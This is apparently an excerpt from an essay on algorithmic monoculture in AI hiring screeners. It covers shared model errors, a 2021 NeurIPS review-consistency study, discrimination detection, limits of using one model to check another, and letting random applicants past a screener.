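Models may agree because they judge well, which is how Bone and colleagues explain most of the extra agreement after post-training. People often disagree because their judgments are inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same 882 papers in 2021, each rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. A second committee gives both good and bad papers another chance.

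A hiring market that uses AI screeners fails only if the screeners share mistakes or narrow people's chances in a way that is wrong even when each decision is accurate. Evidence that the screeners agree is not enough to show that either is happening.

Hedden and Raghavan expect discrimination to be easier to find under a single algorithm because its ranking directly determines who gets a job. With many algorithms, who gets a job also depends on how their rankings combine and which firm hires first. The pymetrics study, which relied on one vendor's records, supports part of this argument. A correction by that vendor could have reached many employers at once.

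Language models offer less of this advantage, because employers that use the same model through different vendors have no shared records. They can repeat each other's errors, and no one can inspect their decisions together. A single developer could still correct the underlying model, but would first have to discover the error.

Using one AI model to check another may not reveal the other model's mistakes. The judging experiment by Goel and colleagues suggests that the checker is most likely to miss mistakes that both models make. Employers would get more independent evidence of a screener's mistakes by letting a random group of applicants past it, as Sarah Bana proposes.
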